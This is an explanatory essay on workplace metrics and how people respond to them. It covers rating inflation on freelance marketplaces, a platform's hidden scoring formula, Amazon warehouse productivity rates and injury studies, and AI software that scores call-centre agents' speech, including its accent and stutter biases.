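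Freelancers also push ratings up. The management researchers Hatim Rahman and Lindsey Cameron studied a freelance site they call FindWork. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their “Digital Boss”* (2022), some freelancers told clients before starting that they would take the job only in return for a five-star rating. Others offered a discount for a high rating, or asked a client they trusted to split one project into several contracts so that each would bring a rating. A freelancer who sensed that a job was going badly might cancel it and lose the pay rather than risk a low rating. In a survey of clients on the marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, 20% said they had felt pressure to leave more positive feedback.

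If ratings inflate because giving a bad one is unpleasant for the rater, they should inflate less when a bad rating hurts no particular person. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings of films and other products are lower and more spread out than ratings of people, and sometimes fall over time. They also cite a study by Proserpio and Zervas of a travel website where hotels began replying to bad reviews. Fewer customers then left bad reviews, although the hotels had not improved. The replies may have reminded customers that someone would read what they wrote.

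### What happened when private feedback became public

Clients were more honest in private, so the company tried to use their private ratings. In March 2015 it announced that it would show each freelancer's average private rating on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers usually couldn't tell which client had given which rating. Private ratings could now affect freelancers' income, but freelancers still had little chance of punishing a client for a bad one.

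Before the change, the private ratings closely matched those the researchers' model predicted from the written comments. Afterwards the private ratings began to rise, while the predicted ones hardly moved. Over the period after the change, the gap was about 0.13 points wider on the ten-point scale. Some of this appeared at once, and the rest built up by about 0.011 points a month. At that pace the average private rating would climb from 9.1 to the maximum of 10 in about seven years. This projection assumes a steady rise, based on little more than a year of data. The researchers expected the rise to slow near the top, so its eventual size is less certain than its direction.

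The result also suggests that fear of retaliation is not the main reason for generous ratings. Clients became more generous even though the averaging hid who had given which rating, which fits the idea that they did not want to hurt someone's chances of finding work. Filippas and colleagues cite similar evidence from Airbnb, where hiding reviews until both sides had written theirs reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points.

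Much of the distortion in the ratings came from clients, who had no pay at stake and were being kind. The more a rating could help or harm a freelancer, the less honestly clients gave it. Goodhart's law is more often associated with workers who distort a number because their pay depends on it. The 2019 paper concluded that rating systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". The journal version, *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), claims only that the systems become less informative in the long run, which fits the evidence better.

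### Changing the words on the scale

Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, tested whether a different form could get clients to distinguish more between freelancers. They helped design a randomised trial that the same marketplace ran for 90 days in the summer of 2018. Clients who finished a job saw one of six versions of an extra, optional question, chosen at random, except for a small control group that saw no extra question. More than 65,000 clients submitted feedback.

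One version asked clients to rate the freelancer overall from 0 to 5. Another asked the same question but offered words instead of numbers: "terrible", "mediocre", "good", "great", "phenomenal" and "best possible freelancer!" The remaining versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with others they had hired. Each verbal scale had more positive answers than negative ones, so a client could be kind without choosing the top answer.

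On the numerical scale, 80.6% of answers were a five, while the top answer on each verbal scale made up at most 35.8%. Garg and Johari suggest that clients do not feel dishonest giving five stars for mediocre work, because that is what five stars have come to mean, but that calling an adequate translator the best possible freelancer feels more like a lie. In the earlier inequality, better wording increases *b*, so more clients are willing to be honest even if a bad rating does as much harm as before.

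One version of the question told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. If guilt about harming freelancers keeps ratings high, this assurance should have lowered them, but the answers were statistically indistinguishable from those given without it. Clients may have assumed that their answer was private anyway, since the question appeared among the private ones. Some may not have read it carefully. When the site shuffled the order of the answers, clients chose the first one 25.2% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected if position made no difference.

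This inattention is also a reason for caution about the main result. A wider spread of ratings helps clients only if better freelancers get better ratings, and careless answers also widen the spread. Still, carelessness alone cannot explain such a large difference between the numerical and verbal scales.

The new ratings did not visibly rise during the trial, whereas the site's average star rating rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 within three months of its introduction in 2007. But clients who gave many ratings did become more generous, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. Garg and Johari accept that over a longer period clients could also come to routinely choose "best possible freelancer!" for anyone who did the job.

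### A marketplace that hid its formula

A company with useless ratings can also calculate a new score and keep the method secret. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied a freelance marketplace that did this, which he calls TalentFinder. He drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. His later book draws on 118 interviews, according to Katalinić's (2025) review, *Inside the Invisible Cage*.

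Rahman explains in an article for the Marxist Sociology Blog that nearly all of TalentFinder's freelancers had close to five stars, so the site could not use ratings to decide whom to recommend. Instead, it used a score whose criteria it hid from the freelancers. After a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some did not change, and some fell even though the freelancer could not find anything that had gone wrong. One of the highest-rated freelancers compared the score to getting a grade in a class without knowing what the grade was for.

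Freelancers tried to work out the formula and compared notes, but could not confirm their theories. A tactic that seemed to help one person did nothing for another, or stopped working when the company changed the algorithm. They had no way to appeal or to ask for an explanation. In his dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) called this "superstitious reactivity", because people changed their behaviour without being able to check whether it affected their success. For example, a freelancer whose score goes up in the week they rewrite their profile may keep rewriting it for years.

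Rahman uses the term "invisible cage" for control in which people cannot predict what will bring success or when the criteria will change. Law school deans, by contrast, disliked their ranking but could read its formula and decide how to respond. The name plays on the "iron cage", an image associated with the sociologist Max Weber that describes life under rigid but rational rules.

Some freelancers responded by experimenting with ways to raise their scores, and others by limiting what they did on the site. Limiting activity can make sense for someone whose score is already high, because any new project might lower it for reasons the freelancer cannot foresee. But it also means that good freelancers turn down work to protect their scores.

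Rahman found that freelancers' success did not fully explain how they responded. Their responses also depended on whether they relied on the site for work and whether their score had fallen. Those who relied on the site and whose score had fallen sometimes tried to persuade clients to work with them outside it. They risked losing their accounts, but clients who moved off the site could keep hiring them regardless of their score. Freelancers who did not rely on the site looked for other sources of work, but even they found it hard to leave because no other platform gave the same access to clients.

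The blogger Gaskell reports, in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, that freelancers were especially afraid of an unexplained drop in their score if they had been through one before or needed the income. This is consistent with freelancers responding to incentives, since the same drop does more harm to someone with no other work. But how they interpret the algorithm matters too, as interpretation did in the newsrooms Christin studied. For *Algorithms and their Affordances* (2022), Bellesia and colleagues interviewed skilled freelancers on a major platform. Some saw the algorithm as a barrier, while others saw it as a way to be noticed, an extension of themselves or a rule of the game. These views helped explain how freelancers felt and acted over time.

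### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies have a serious argument for hiding a formula, because anyone who knows exactly what an algorithm counts can produce more of it. On other platforms, sellers have paid for good reviews and video makers have bought views. The economists' multitask argument also supports some secrecy, since a freelancer who does not know what counts has a reason to do the whole job well.

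Private feedback can also be more accurate. Garg and Johari cite a test at the freelance site oDesk in which private ratings predicted a freelancer's later ratings, both private and public, better than public ratings did. This supports keeping each client's answers confidential, but a site could do that and still tell freelancers which qualities it asks about and how much each one counts.

Apart from any fear of gaming, companies probably prefer opacity partly because revealing less makes them less exposed to lawsuits, Rahman told the unSILOed Podcast in *Episode 511*. In *Hatim Rahman's "Inside the Invisible Cage"* (2024), an essay about one page of his book, he quotes a clause in TalentFinder's terms of service that lets the company remove feedback it considers inconsistent with its "business interests", without obliging it to remove anything. None of the people he interviewed indicated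 that they had read these agreements. The same terms described the company as merely a marketplace where clients and freelancers find each other, although its algorithms decided how visible each of them was, according to an extract from the book in Fast Company Middle East's *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*.

Freelancers cannot learn from the hidden score. A freelancer whose score fell because a client thought they answered messages slowly could fix this within a week, but only if they knew the reason. The score can still help the company choose whom to recommend, but it does little to improve anyone's work. Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. *Resilience through resistance*, an article about workers under algorithmic control, cites a survey in which 34% of workers on freelance platforms said that someone had rejected their work, and many thought the rejections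 were unjustified. Freelancers who cannot see what went into their score cannot tell whether such a rejection lowered it.

The company also loses revenue when freelancers and clients arrange jobs elsewhere, and it becomes less useful to clients if good freelancers leave or take fewer projects. Rahman's research doesn't show how large these losses were, or whether the hidden score was better than the star ratings at identifying good freelancers. If it was, clients benefited in a way that interviews with frustrated freelancers would not reveal.

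*The Future of Work Under Platform Capitalism* (2025), a review of Rahman's book by the sociologist Vertesi, raises a related objection. In her view, Rahman saw TalentFinder from the position of its workers, far from the people making decisions, and this may have made the algorithm seem more like a deliberate system of control than it was. She thinks the company kept changing its rules mainly to satisfy investors. She compares it with a start-up that Benjamin Shestakofsky calls AllDone in his book about working there as a manager. At AllDone, the pressure came from investors, the founders paid little attention to workers' concerns, and the supposed matching algorithm was actually a team of people in the Philippines. The AllDone case cannot establish what TalentFinder's managers intended. Their motive makes little practical difference to a freelancer whose score has fallen, but it matters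 for choosing a remedy, because a company that changes its rules to please investors may keep changing them after it has published them.

Rahman's *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024) describes a system in which these changes continue without notice or explanation. Vertesi reports that TalentFinder regularly revised its contracts, ranking system and profile displays, and that constantly having to adapt exhausted workers. Katalinić mentions two of Rahman's proposed remedies, "episodic transparency" and giving a wider range of people a say in designing the algorithms. Under the first, a company could presumably disclose its criteria from time to time without making every detail permanently public. Companies have a much stronger case for keeping exact weights and fraud checks secret than for hiding why a particular freelancer's score fell, because a freelancer who learns that a client found the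 work late can mostly use this information by delivering on time.

### Replacing stars with a thumb

The choice of rating scale can affect which workers earn more, even when everyone knows how the rating works. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied a home-services platform in the United States and Canada that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They analysed 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings, according to *Thumbs Up*, Rice Business' summary of their 2025 article in *Nature*.

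Under the star system, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. Ratings were inflated, with about 85% of customers giving five stars, so most workers' averages were close together near the top of the scale and a small difference could put someone in a lower pay bracket.

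The researchers' explanation depends on the same inflation. A customer with a mild prejudice may give a non-white worker four stars for a job that would have earned a white worker five, and still consider four a good rating. But it counts as a bad one in the platform's pay formula. With only two options, the customer would have to rate good work as bad to mark the worker down, and fewer people are willing to do that.

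The platform made the switch without announcing it, so customers could not prepare for it or stay away. Afterwards, white and non-white workers both received a thumbs up about 95% of the time and the pay gap closed, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a research centre that published a brief on the study. As in the truck study, comparing two groups rules out causes that affected everyone alike. Another change that helped only non-white workers at the same moment could still explain the result, though the sudden switch makes this less likely. According to Rice Business' list of findings, the switch removed the disparity entirely for new workers. Workers who already had years of star ratings may have fared differently.

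Because field data alone can't show that the two groups worked equally well, the researchers ran online experiments in which people rated white and non-white workers whose performance was the same. Their own account, *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, reports that people reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, and that the thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale reduced this effect. Telling people to focus on whether the work was good or bad also helped, even when they still used stars. So the benefit may come partly from a clearer question, not only from fewer possible answers. Garg and Johari's trial also showed that people rate differently when the answers have a definite meaning.

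Garg and Johari's remedy was meant to spread ratings out so that clients could find the best freelancers, but the thumbs put almost everyone together at the top. Suppose one plumber satisfies 95% of customers and another 90%. The first has about a 36% chance of getting 20 thumbs up in a row and the second about 12%, so a perfect record after 20 jobs is only weak evidence of which plumber is better.

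The thumbs-up researchers argue that this loss matters less than it seems, because inflated stars did not separate workers well either. They suggest that companies needing more detail ask several specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time. Their field data cover one company and only male workers, and they call for replication. Several clear questions might preserve more information than a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down while leaving less room for prejudice than stars, but neither trial tested that combination on a real marketplace.

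## Productivity rates in Amazon warehouses

Software in Amazon's warehouses calculates how many tasks each worker completes in an hour, which workers call their rate. Many can see their rate on a screen throughout the day, and most learn roughly how the software calculates it. Freelancers on TalentFinder, by contrast, had to guess what their score measured and often had to wait until a project ended to see it change.

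*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) examines how workers experience the rate. Cheon followed three of the workers' online communities over two years and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 US states. She had no access to the buildings and interviewed no managers. People who join a forum about their job may have more complaints, or know more tricks, than their colleagues. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens in the warehouses than of how often it happens.

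The other main source is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee, which Senator Bernie Sanders then chaired. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The report is openly hostile to the company, but it quotes internal studies and letters from Amazon's lawyers that outsiders rarely see.

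### From barcodes to a rate

Every item, shelf, container, workstation and worker's badge has a barcode. Workers start by scanning their badge, which links their later scans to them. Someone who puts goods away then scans an item and the shelf it goes on, and repeats this all day. The software records the time, object and place of each scan. The rate is the number of items per hour, takt time is Amazon's term for the average gap between items, and a long gap counts as idle time.

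Amazon did not explain this to every new worker. One of Cheon's interviewees began to wonder about it in his first week, when managers kept telling him how many packages he had handled.

A rate of 300 items an hour allows 12 seconds for each. At that pace, a worker who spends ten minutes of the hour walking to the toilet and back finishes only 250. To reach 300, they would have to handle each item in 10 seconds. One worker told the Senate staff that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over a whole shift, including any time he spent in the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine.

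Pickers, who fetch goods for orders, told the staff they were expected to pick up to 450 items an hour in warehouses with robots. Workers who heat-seal small packages reported a rate of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. That adds up to 5,400 packages in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

Workers also learn how they compare with each other. A manager told one packer in a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th out of 63. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. Its lawyers told the committee that it compares each eligible worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says this rarely happens. The system covers only entry-level workers who have worked there for at least 160 hours.

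The committee's staff call the denial a word game, since hundreds of workers described expected rates and one supplied a photograph of them on a whiteboard. But the distinction between a quota and a ranking matters, because three pickers in a group of 60 are always among the slowest 5%, however fast the group works. In 2020 Amazon's rule also required that the worker's rate be no more than half the expected rate, which would protect most people at the bottom of a fast group. The staff could not establish whether this condition still applies.

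Amazon has separate rules for idle time. It used to start counting "time off task" five minutes after a worker's last scan. It now uses the term only for workers with more than an hour of unexplained idle time in a shift, but it can discipline workers for less. In December 2023, a worker in Washington state had 48 idle minutes and said they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking to and from the toilet and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34.

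### Work that leaves no scan

The scanners record what workers call direct labour: receiving, shelving, picking and packing. Restocking a packing station or teaching a new colleague produces few or no scans. One of Cheon's interviewees, who trained others, had to enter a code by hand to explain why she seemed idle.

The record of direct labour has errors too. Scanners log people out in the middle of a task. When a conveyor belt stops, the packers' rates fall. A bulky item may count the same as a chocolate bar, though it takes three times as long. One worker said he had to work faster after his 15-minute break to make up for it.

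Managers have to correct these errors. When the software shows a gap, the manager asks the worker what happened and decides whether to excuse it. One woman's record showed an hour's break she had not taken. Her managers believed her, but she thought this was because she was on good terms with them and that other people might not be so lucky. Cheon and Erickson call managers in this role "context probers". The flaws in Amazon's tracking gave managers a new kind of power over their staff, whereas some earlier writers had expected algorithms to leave warehouse managers with little authority.

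Managers also have figures to meet. One interviewee said managers moved hours around in the system to make their own team's output per hour look better. This is a worker's account, and Cheon had no managers to ask about it. If it is true, managers have a reason to distort the record that they also correct.

Many workers complained of being treated as numbers. Amazon evidently knows this, since it asks in one staff survey whether a worker's manager treats them "more like a number than a person". Two interviewees who had helped to run shifts admitted treating workers this way. One said that on busy days she would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget even to say hello. She kept reminding herself not to treat colleagues as numbers and was frustrated by how easily she forgot. Her job explains this better than a lack of sympathy does, because she had to reach a total and the screen showed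 her people only as contributions to it.

### Tricks and work games

Workers call their ways of raising a rate or stretching a break "tricks." Some reorder their scans so the gaps look shorter, or scan without walking to the shelf. Some do the quick items first to build a margin for the slow ones. Others avoid slow assignments, use the few minutes before a gap gets noticed, or ask a friend to scan something for them while they are away.

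Only some of this is gaming in the strict sense. A worker who shelves ten identical books together, instead of one by one as the software expects, may really be working faster. But if he miscounts, the stock records will be wrong and his rate will still look excellent. A picker who gets rid of a slow route passes it to a colleague, whose rate falls. The company gains nothing from this, but if it ranks workers by rate, the handoff could decide which of the two gets a warning.

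Cheon and Erickson explain why people put so much effort into tricks by drawing on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a job in a factory and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The machine operators earned a bonus for beating a quota and treated this as a game called "making out". Burawoy became absorbed in it himself and did not think the extra money explained why. Winning made dull work bearable and gave the operators some sense of control, and it also produced more for the employer. He argued that people who are busy trying to win a game stop questioning its rules, so they work hard without anyone forcing them to.

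Cheon and Erickson sort the warehouse tricks into three forms of resistance according to how far the worker goes along with the game:

- **Active consenting-resistance** accepts the goal of a good rate and exploits the tracking to reach it. A worker who fits a toilet trip into the few minutes before the system flags idle time is doing this.
- **Passive consenting-resistance** breaks a rule unnoticed while the work continues, as when someone rests on a sturdy box at a workstation that has no chair.
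- **Non-consenting resistance** avoids the work altogether, for example by faking a phone's location to clock in from somewhere else.

Most of the recorded tricks were active ones, which largely suit the employer because they keep rates high. But "consent" describes Amazon less well than it described Burawoy's factory. His colleagues earned extra pay, whereas the Senate staff found that Amazon workers get no bonus for meeting their rates and may be disciplined if they fall behind. Workers who play the game to avoid a warning have not consented to it in the same sense. Fear is not the only motive, though, since one interviewee described his trick for shelving books with obvious pride.

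Amazon has also installed its own games. At many workstations, a worker's speed advances a computer game, and a leaderboard shows how they compare with others. According to an internal management tool, the games raise productivity by 20% over time among workers who use them, compared with those who don't, but faster workers may be keener to play. Cheon and Erickson distinguish these games from the tricks because management designed them.

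### Do the rates cause injuries?

Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, against 4.8 for all American warehouses. The Senate HELP Committee staff calculated that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses of 1,000 or more workers, which averaged 5.4. But most Amazon warehouses are smaller than that, and Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in the large ones, so the 5.4 average is based mostly on its own workers.

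Amazon also points out that its injury rate has fallen by more than a quarter since 2019, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the rate has fallen by only about 10% since 2017. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reports that Amazon's injury rate in 2024 was still more than 80% above the company's target for 2025, and that its serious injury rate was nearly twice that of other warehouses.

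The injury rate is also a performance measure, and companies can influence it. Employers must report injuries that need more than first aid, and the Senate staff allege that Amazon's on-site clinics keep cases unrecorded by delaying referrals to doctors. The Nation (2024) cites a finding by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, that injuries leading to a change of duties were 5.1 per 100 workers at Amazon and 1.6 at other warehouses. An Amazon representative replied that such categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes. A company that moves injured people to lighter work will record more of these cases than one that sends them home. This could explain part of that gap, but not the gap in total injuries.

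None of these figures shows that the rates cause the injuries. Amazon's own researchers studied whether they do after injuries fell by 40% early in the pandemic, when the company had stopped disciplining workers for slowness and was offering unlimited unpaid leave. Their study, Project Soteria, used data on about 423,000 employees and 42 possible factors. Injuries were more likely where people handled more items an hour, and in some warehouses a worker's risk doubled after a first written warning for working too slowly. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

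The team asked to keep the pause on discipline while it continued its research. Senior managers refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without harming productivity or delivery times.

In 2022 a second internal team, Core AI, re-examined Soteria's later data and reached the opposite conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some people are both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". But it had no data on the rates workers were expected to reach, and it could not follow individuals over time, which matters because people slow down when they are hurt. A man in Pennsylvania told the Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder.

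The same problem weakens Soteria's results, although the Senate staff do not raise it there. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and only later report the injury, in which case the warning did not cause it. A worker may also have used up their leave because they were already unwell. The pandemic comparison has a different weakness, since much besides the discipline changed in March 2020. Amazon resumed speed-related discipline that October, and its injury rate rose from 6.59 in 2020 to 7.64 in 2021. The rate then fell for two years with the discipline still in place.

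A third internal study, Project Elderwand, looked at back injuries among pickers in warehouses with robots. It proposed a limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398, and estimated that this would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The limit is also 19.1% below the average, so the estimate seems to be based on risk falling in proportion to picks. But Elderwand also found that each extra 100 picks raised the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%.

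The most direct test was a 2021 pilot at one Washington warehouse, which moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. In early results, muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Picking rates fell from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but ended above 300. The trial was short and limited to one site, and it reduced the time people spent repeating a movement without changing how fast they had to do it.

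Fast, repetitive work almost certainly injures some people. Amazon's own ergonomics policy rates such injuries as "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of a shift, and federal inspectors have recommended fewer repetitions at several of its warehouses. It remains unclear how much of Amazon's high injury rate comes from its targets and warnings, and how much from heavy goods or from jobs that would be repetitive at any speed.

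### Amazon's reply and the New York investigation

Amazon rejected the Senate report as "fundamentally flawed" and Soteria as "analytically unsound", Common Dreams reported. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reports that Washington state regulators had also found a link between speed and injuries. But Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024) says Amazon pointed to a decision that year in which a judge in the state threw out the regulators' citations. The ruling is a setback for the regulators' case, but their failure to prove a violation does not prove that the pace is safe.

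Amazon said of Elderwand that a trial had shown the proposed remedy, software that would make pickers take breaks when they worked too fast, to be "ineffective", according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. In testimony that Amazon's lawyers cited to the committee, a company witness said the software had been unable to enforce the limit. The trial therefore showed that the software did not work, but it did not establish whether fewer picks would prevent injuries.

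The dispute has since moved to New York. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). In early November the department opened an investigation of JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by the Open Society Foundations, which fund the union's campaign there. Workers at JFK8 say Amazon has evaded state laws on warehouse quotas and injuries.

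### Reactions inside the record

Investigators who want to know whether speed causes injuries will probably turn to the scan records, which show who moved what and when. But the workers knew about the scanners, and the records reflect how they responded. A picker who has found a way to avoid walking appears fast and healthy, and may be healthy partly because of the trick. The man with the injured shoulder appears slow and injured. A third worker's idle hour is missing because a manager liked her and deleted it. An analyst who compared the three could easily conclude, as Core AI did, that faster workers are safer.

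The same records also influence what counts as slow. When Amazon ranks workers against each other, the tricks some workers use raise the pace that others have to match. A new picker who follows the official routine exactly may rank in the bottom 5% because more experienced colleagues deviate from it.

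## AI that scores how workers speak to customers

Whether a call-centre agent was helpful is a matter of judgment, unlike the easily counted events that a warehouse scanner records, such as a worker putting a box on a shelf. Supervisors used to make that judgment by listening to a few of each agent's calls. AI lets employers score every call, and some now use similar software on conversations at drive-through windows.

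### From a recording to a score

First, a speech-recognition model transcribes the recording, timestamps each word and separates the agent's words from the customer's. Software can then calculate how long the silences lasted and how often one person talked over the other.

Next, the software looks for particular phrases, such as a greeting or a legally required warning. Older tools needed an exact match, while newer ones can recognise the same idea in different words.

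Developers can train a model to estimate the sentiment of new sentences by using examples that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral. Some products also analyse the pitch, loudness and pace of speech. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) examined vendors' technical documents and marketing. Some vendors claimed to rate friendliness and empathy from tone of voice, although the EU now bans most software that infers workers' emotions this way. Others sold tools that tell agents how to speak during a call, which one vendor described as a way to "implement empathy at scale". Christl could not establish how employers use these features.

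A language model can also mark calls, as supervisors used to. The employer gives it the transcript and a list of questions, such as whether the agent understood the problem and offered a suitable solution, and the model marks the agent on each one. It can give credit for a clear explanation that contains none of the expected phrases. The software then combines the phrases, silences, sentiment and marks into one score per call, and averages each agent's scores over a week or a month.

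Scoring every call removes the unfairness of judging agents on a small sample. If an agent handles 80% of calls well and a supervisor picks five at random, there is a 26% chance that three or fewer are good and a 33% chance that all five are. The same agent could look poor one month and perfect the next. Over 1,000 calls, the share of good ones will almost always be between 77% and 83%.

Scoring more calls does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If the software misinterprets an agent's accent and wrongly marks down 5% of their calls, it will keep doing so every month. An equally skilled colleague will keep ranking higher, and the gap will look reliable because it is based on so many calls.

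### Accents, stammers and angry customers

Engineers measure transcription mistakes with the word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (*N*):

*word error rate = (S + D + I) / N*

If a customer says "I can't accept that" and the transcript has "I can accept that", one word in four is wrong, so the error rate is 25%. That small error turns a refusal into an agreement.

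*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so error rates are probably much lower now, but the gap may not have closed.

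Stuttering also causes speech-recognition errors. For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea and colleagues had 91 people who stutter record voice commands and dictation. The researchers adjusted a consumer speech-recognition system and reduced its word error rate for these speakers from 25.4% to 9.9%. Developers can therefore fix much of the problem if they test their software on people whose speech it transcribes poorly.

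Small differences in how accurately software recognises workers' speech can become large differences in their scores. Suppose an employer requires three phrases in every call, and the software recognises each one 98% of the time for one agent and 90% of the time for another. If the errors are independent, the first agent gets full marks on 94% of calls and the second on only 73%, even though both say all three phrases every time. A bad line may cause the software to miss all three phrases at once, which would narrow the gap.

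These studies tested transcription rather than call scores. An employer could check whether a particular product is unfair by asking trained listeners to score calls handled by agents with different accents, then comparing their scores with the software's.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out much of what is needed to judge a call. A loud, high voice can mean anger or delight. A customer may be upset about a price rise that the agent had no part in, so agents who take complaints may score worse than those who take new orders. Employers can reduce this problem by comparing agents who handle the same kind of call, or by measuring how the customer's mood changes from the start of the call to the end.

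A worker can also give wrong advice on a friendly call. A language model with access to the company's policies may detect the mistake, but the recording doesn't show whether a promised refund arrived. The employer has to check that through later events, such as whether the customer called again about the same problem.

### What British call-centre workers report

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In the survey, 81.3% reported constant recording. That figure covers only recording, and the researchers give no separate percentage for sentiment analysis.

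The claim that sentiment-related measures can change variable pay by up to 40% comes from the interviews. Union representatives know about pay rules and disputes, but they probably hear more from members with complaints than from satisfied ones. The 40% applies only to variable pay, so for an agent with a £24,000 salary and a £3,000 bonus, the change would be at most £1,200 a year, or about 4% of total pay.

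It is unclear how many workers' scores have dropped without explanation, and a drop alone does not prove that the software is wrong. A supervisor may previously have happened to hear an agent's better calls, or customers may have become angrier for reasons unrelated to the agent. Without seeing the scoring criteria, the agent cannot tell which explanation is right.

Managers and software developers usually assure staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this and suspected that it also analysed tone, and that it could penalise some accents or disadvantage neurodivergent workers. The assurance is hard to reconcile with the use of sentiment analysis, unless the employer calculates sentiment but leaves it out of agents' scores. Pannini and Benassi also found that many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked,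 so their assurances may be sincere but mistaken.

In some call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a low-scoring call. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This compares different workplaces, and employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways. Still, a review may plausibly make a score easier to accept, because the agent at least gets a hearing.

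If managers review the software's scores only when agents ask, they will mostly catch scores that are too low, because agents have no reason to report those that are too high. Confident agents may also ask for more reviews than shy ones. An employer that wants accurate scores would need managers to check some calls at random as well.

### A Philippine trainee and the words that score well

Renzo Bahala, a 21-year-old call-centre trainee in the Philippines, answers calls for a US credit-card company at Concentrix, an outsourcing firm with about 100,000 employees in the country. He told Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, how he adapts to AI that scores the way he speaks to customers.

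Bahala said the program scores his tone and pitch, the mood of the call, his use of positive language, whether he interrupts, how long he puts callers on hold and how quickly he solves the problem. He gets a demerit for every stutter, pause, mispronounced word or departure from the script. His base pay is fixed, but he said he could lose his incentive pay or his job if he repeatedly scored low.

One agent nudges customers towards answers that score well, such as "yes", "perfect" and "great". The program that scores him treats these words as evidence of satisfaction, but an agent can prompt them without making the customer any more satisfied. For example, "So that's all sorted, yes?" is more likely to get a "yes" than "Is anything still unclear?", but the second question is more useful to someone who has misunderstood a repayment date.

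This is a form of gaming, and it also redefines the job, much as the rankings redefined the work of law school careers offices. "It's like we've become the robots," Bahala said. Workers still listen to customers and solve their problems, but their job now also includes speaking without stumbling and getting customers to use the right words.

At Bahala's previous call centre, people checked calls at random, so an occasional mistake or longer conversation could go unnoticed. Now he has to keep his average call between five and seven minutes. Some of the longer conversations were probably with customers who needed the help, though an employer may regard them as wasted time.

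Bahala used to take at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now takes that many before lunch. Monitoring may be one reason, but he also changed employers and has an AI assistant that finds customers' details and suggests answers. Other agents told Rest of World that such assistants made them more efficient. A second Concentrix employee said the assistant also prompts them to slow down, speed up or say something with empathy. If another program then scores that empathy, the score partly measures how well the agent follows prompts.

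Rest of World interviewed six outsourcing workers and a representative of a workers' association, but only Bahala described steering customers' answers. His account shows that an agent can learn to influence a sentiment score, but not how many agents do. Concentrix did not respond to Rest of World's questions.

### Experiments with AI feedback

Interviews cannot show how the same agents would have performed without the software. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment at a large financial technology company whose employees phoned customers about overdue loans. An AI system analysed the calls and advised employees on how to improve.

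The researchers randomly varied whether the feedback came from the AI or from human managers. Separately, they varied which source employees believed it came from. Some employees therefore received AI feedback that they thought a manager had written. This let the researchers separate the quality of the advice from employees' reaction to its source.

Employees who received AI feedback performed about 13% better than those who received it from managers. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI performed about 5% worse than those who believed it came from a manager. They trusted AI feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them. The effect was weaker among people who had worked at the company longer.

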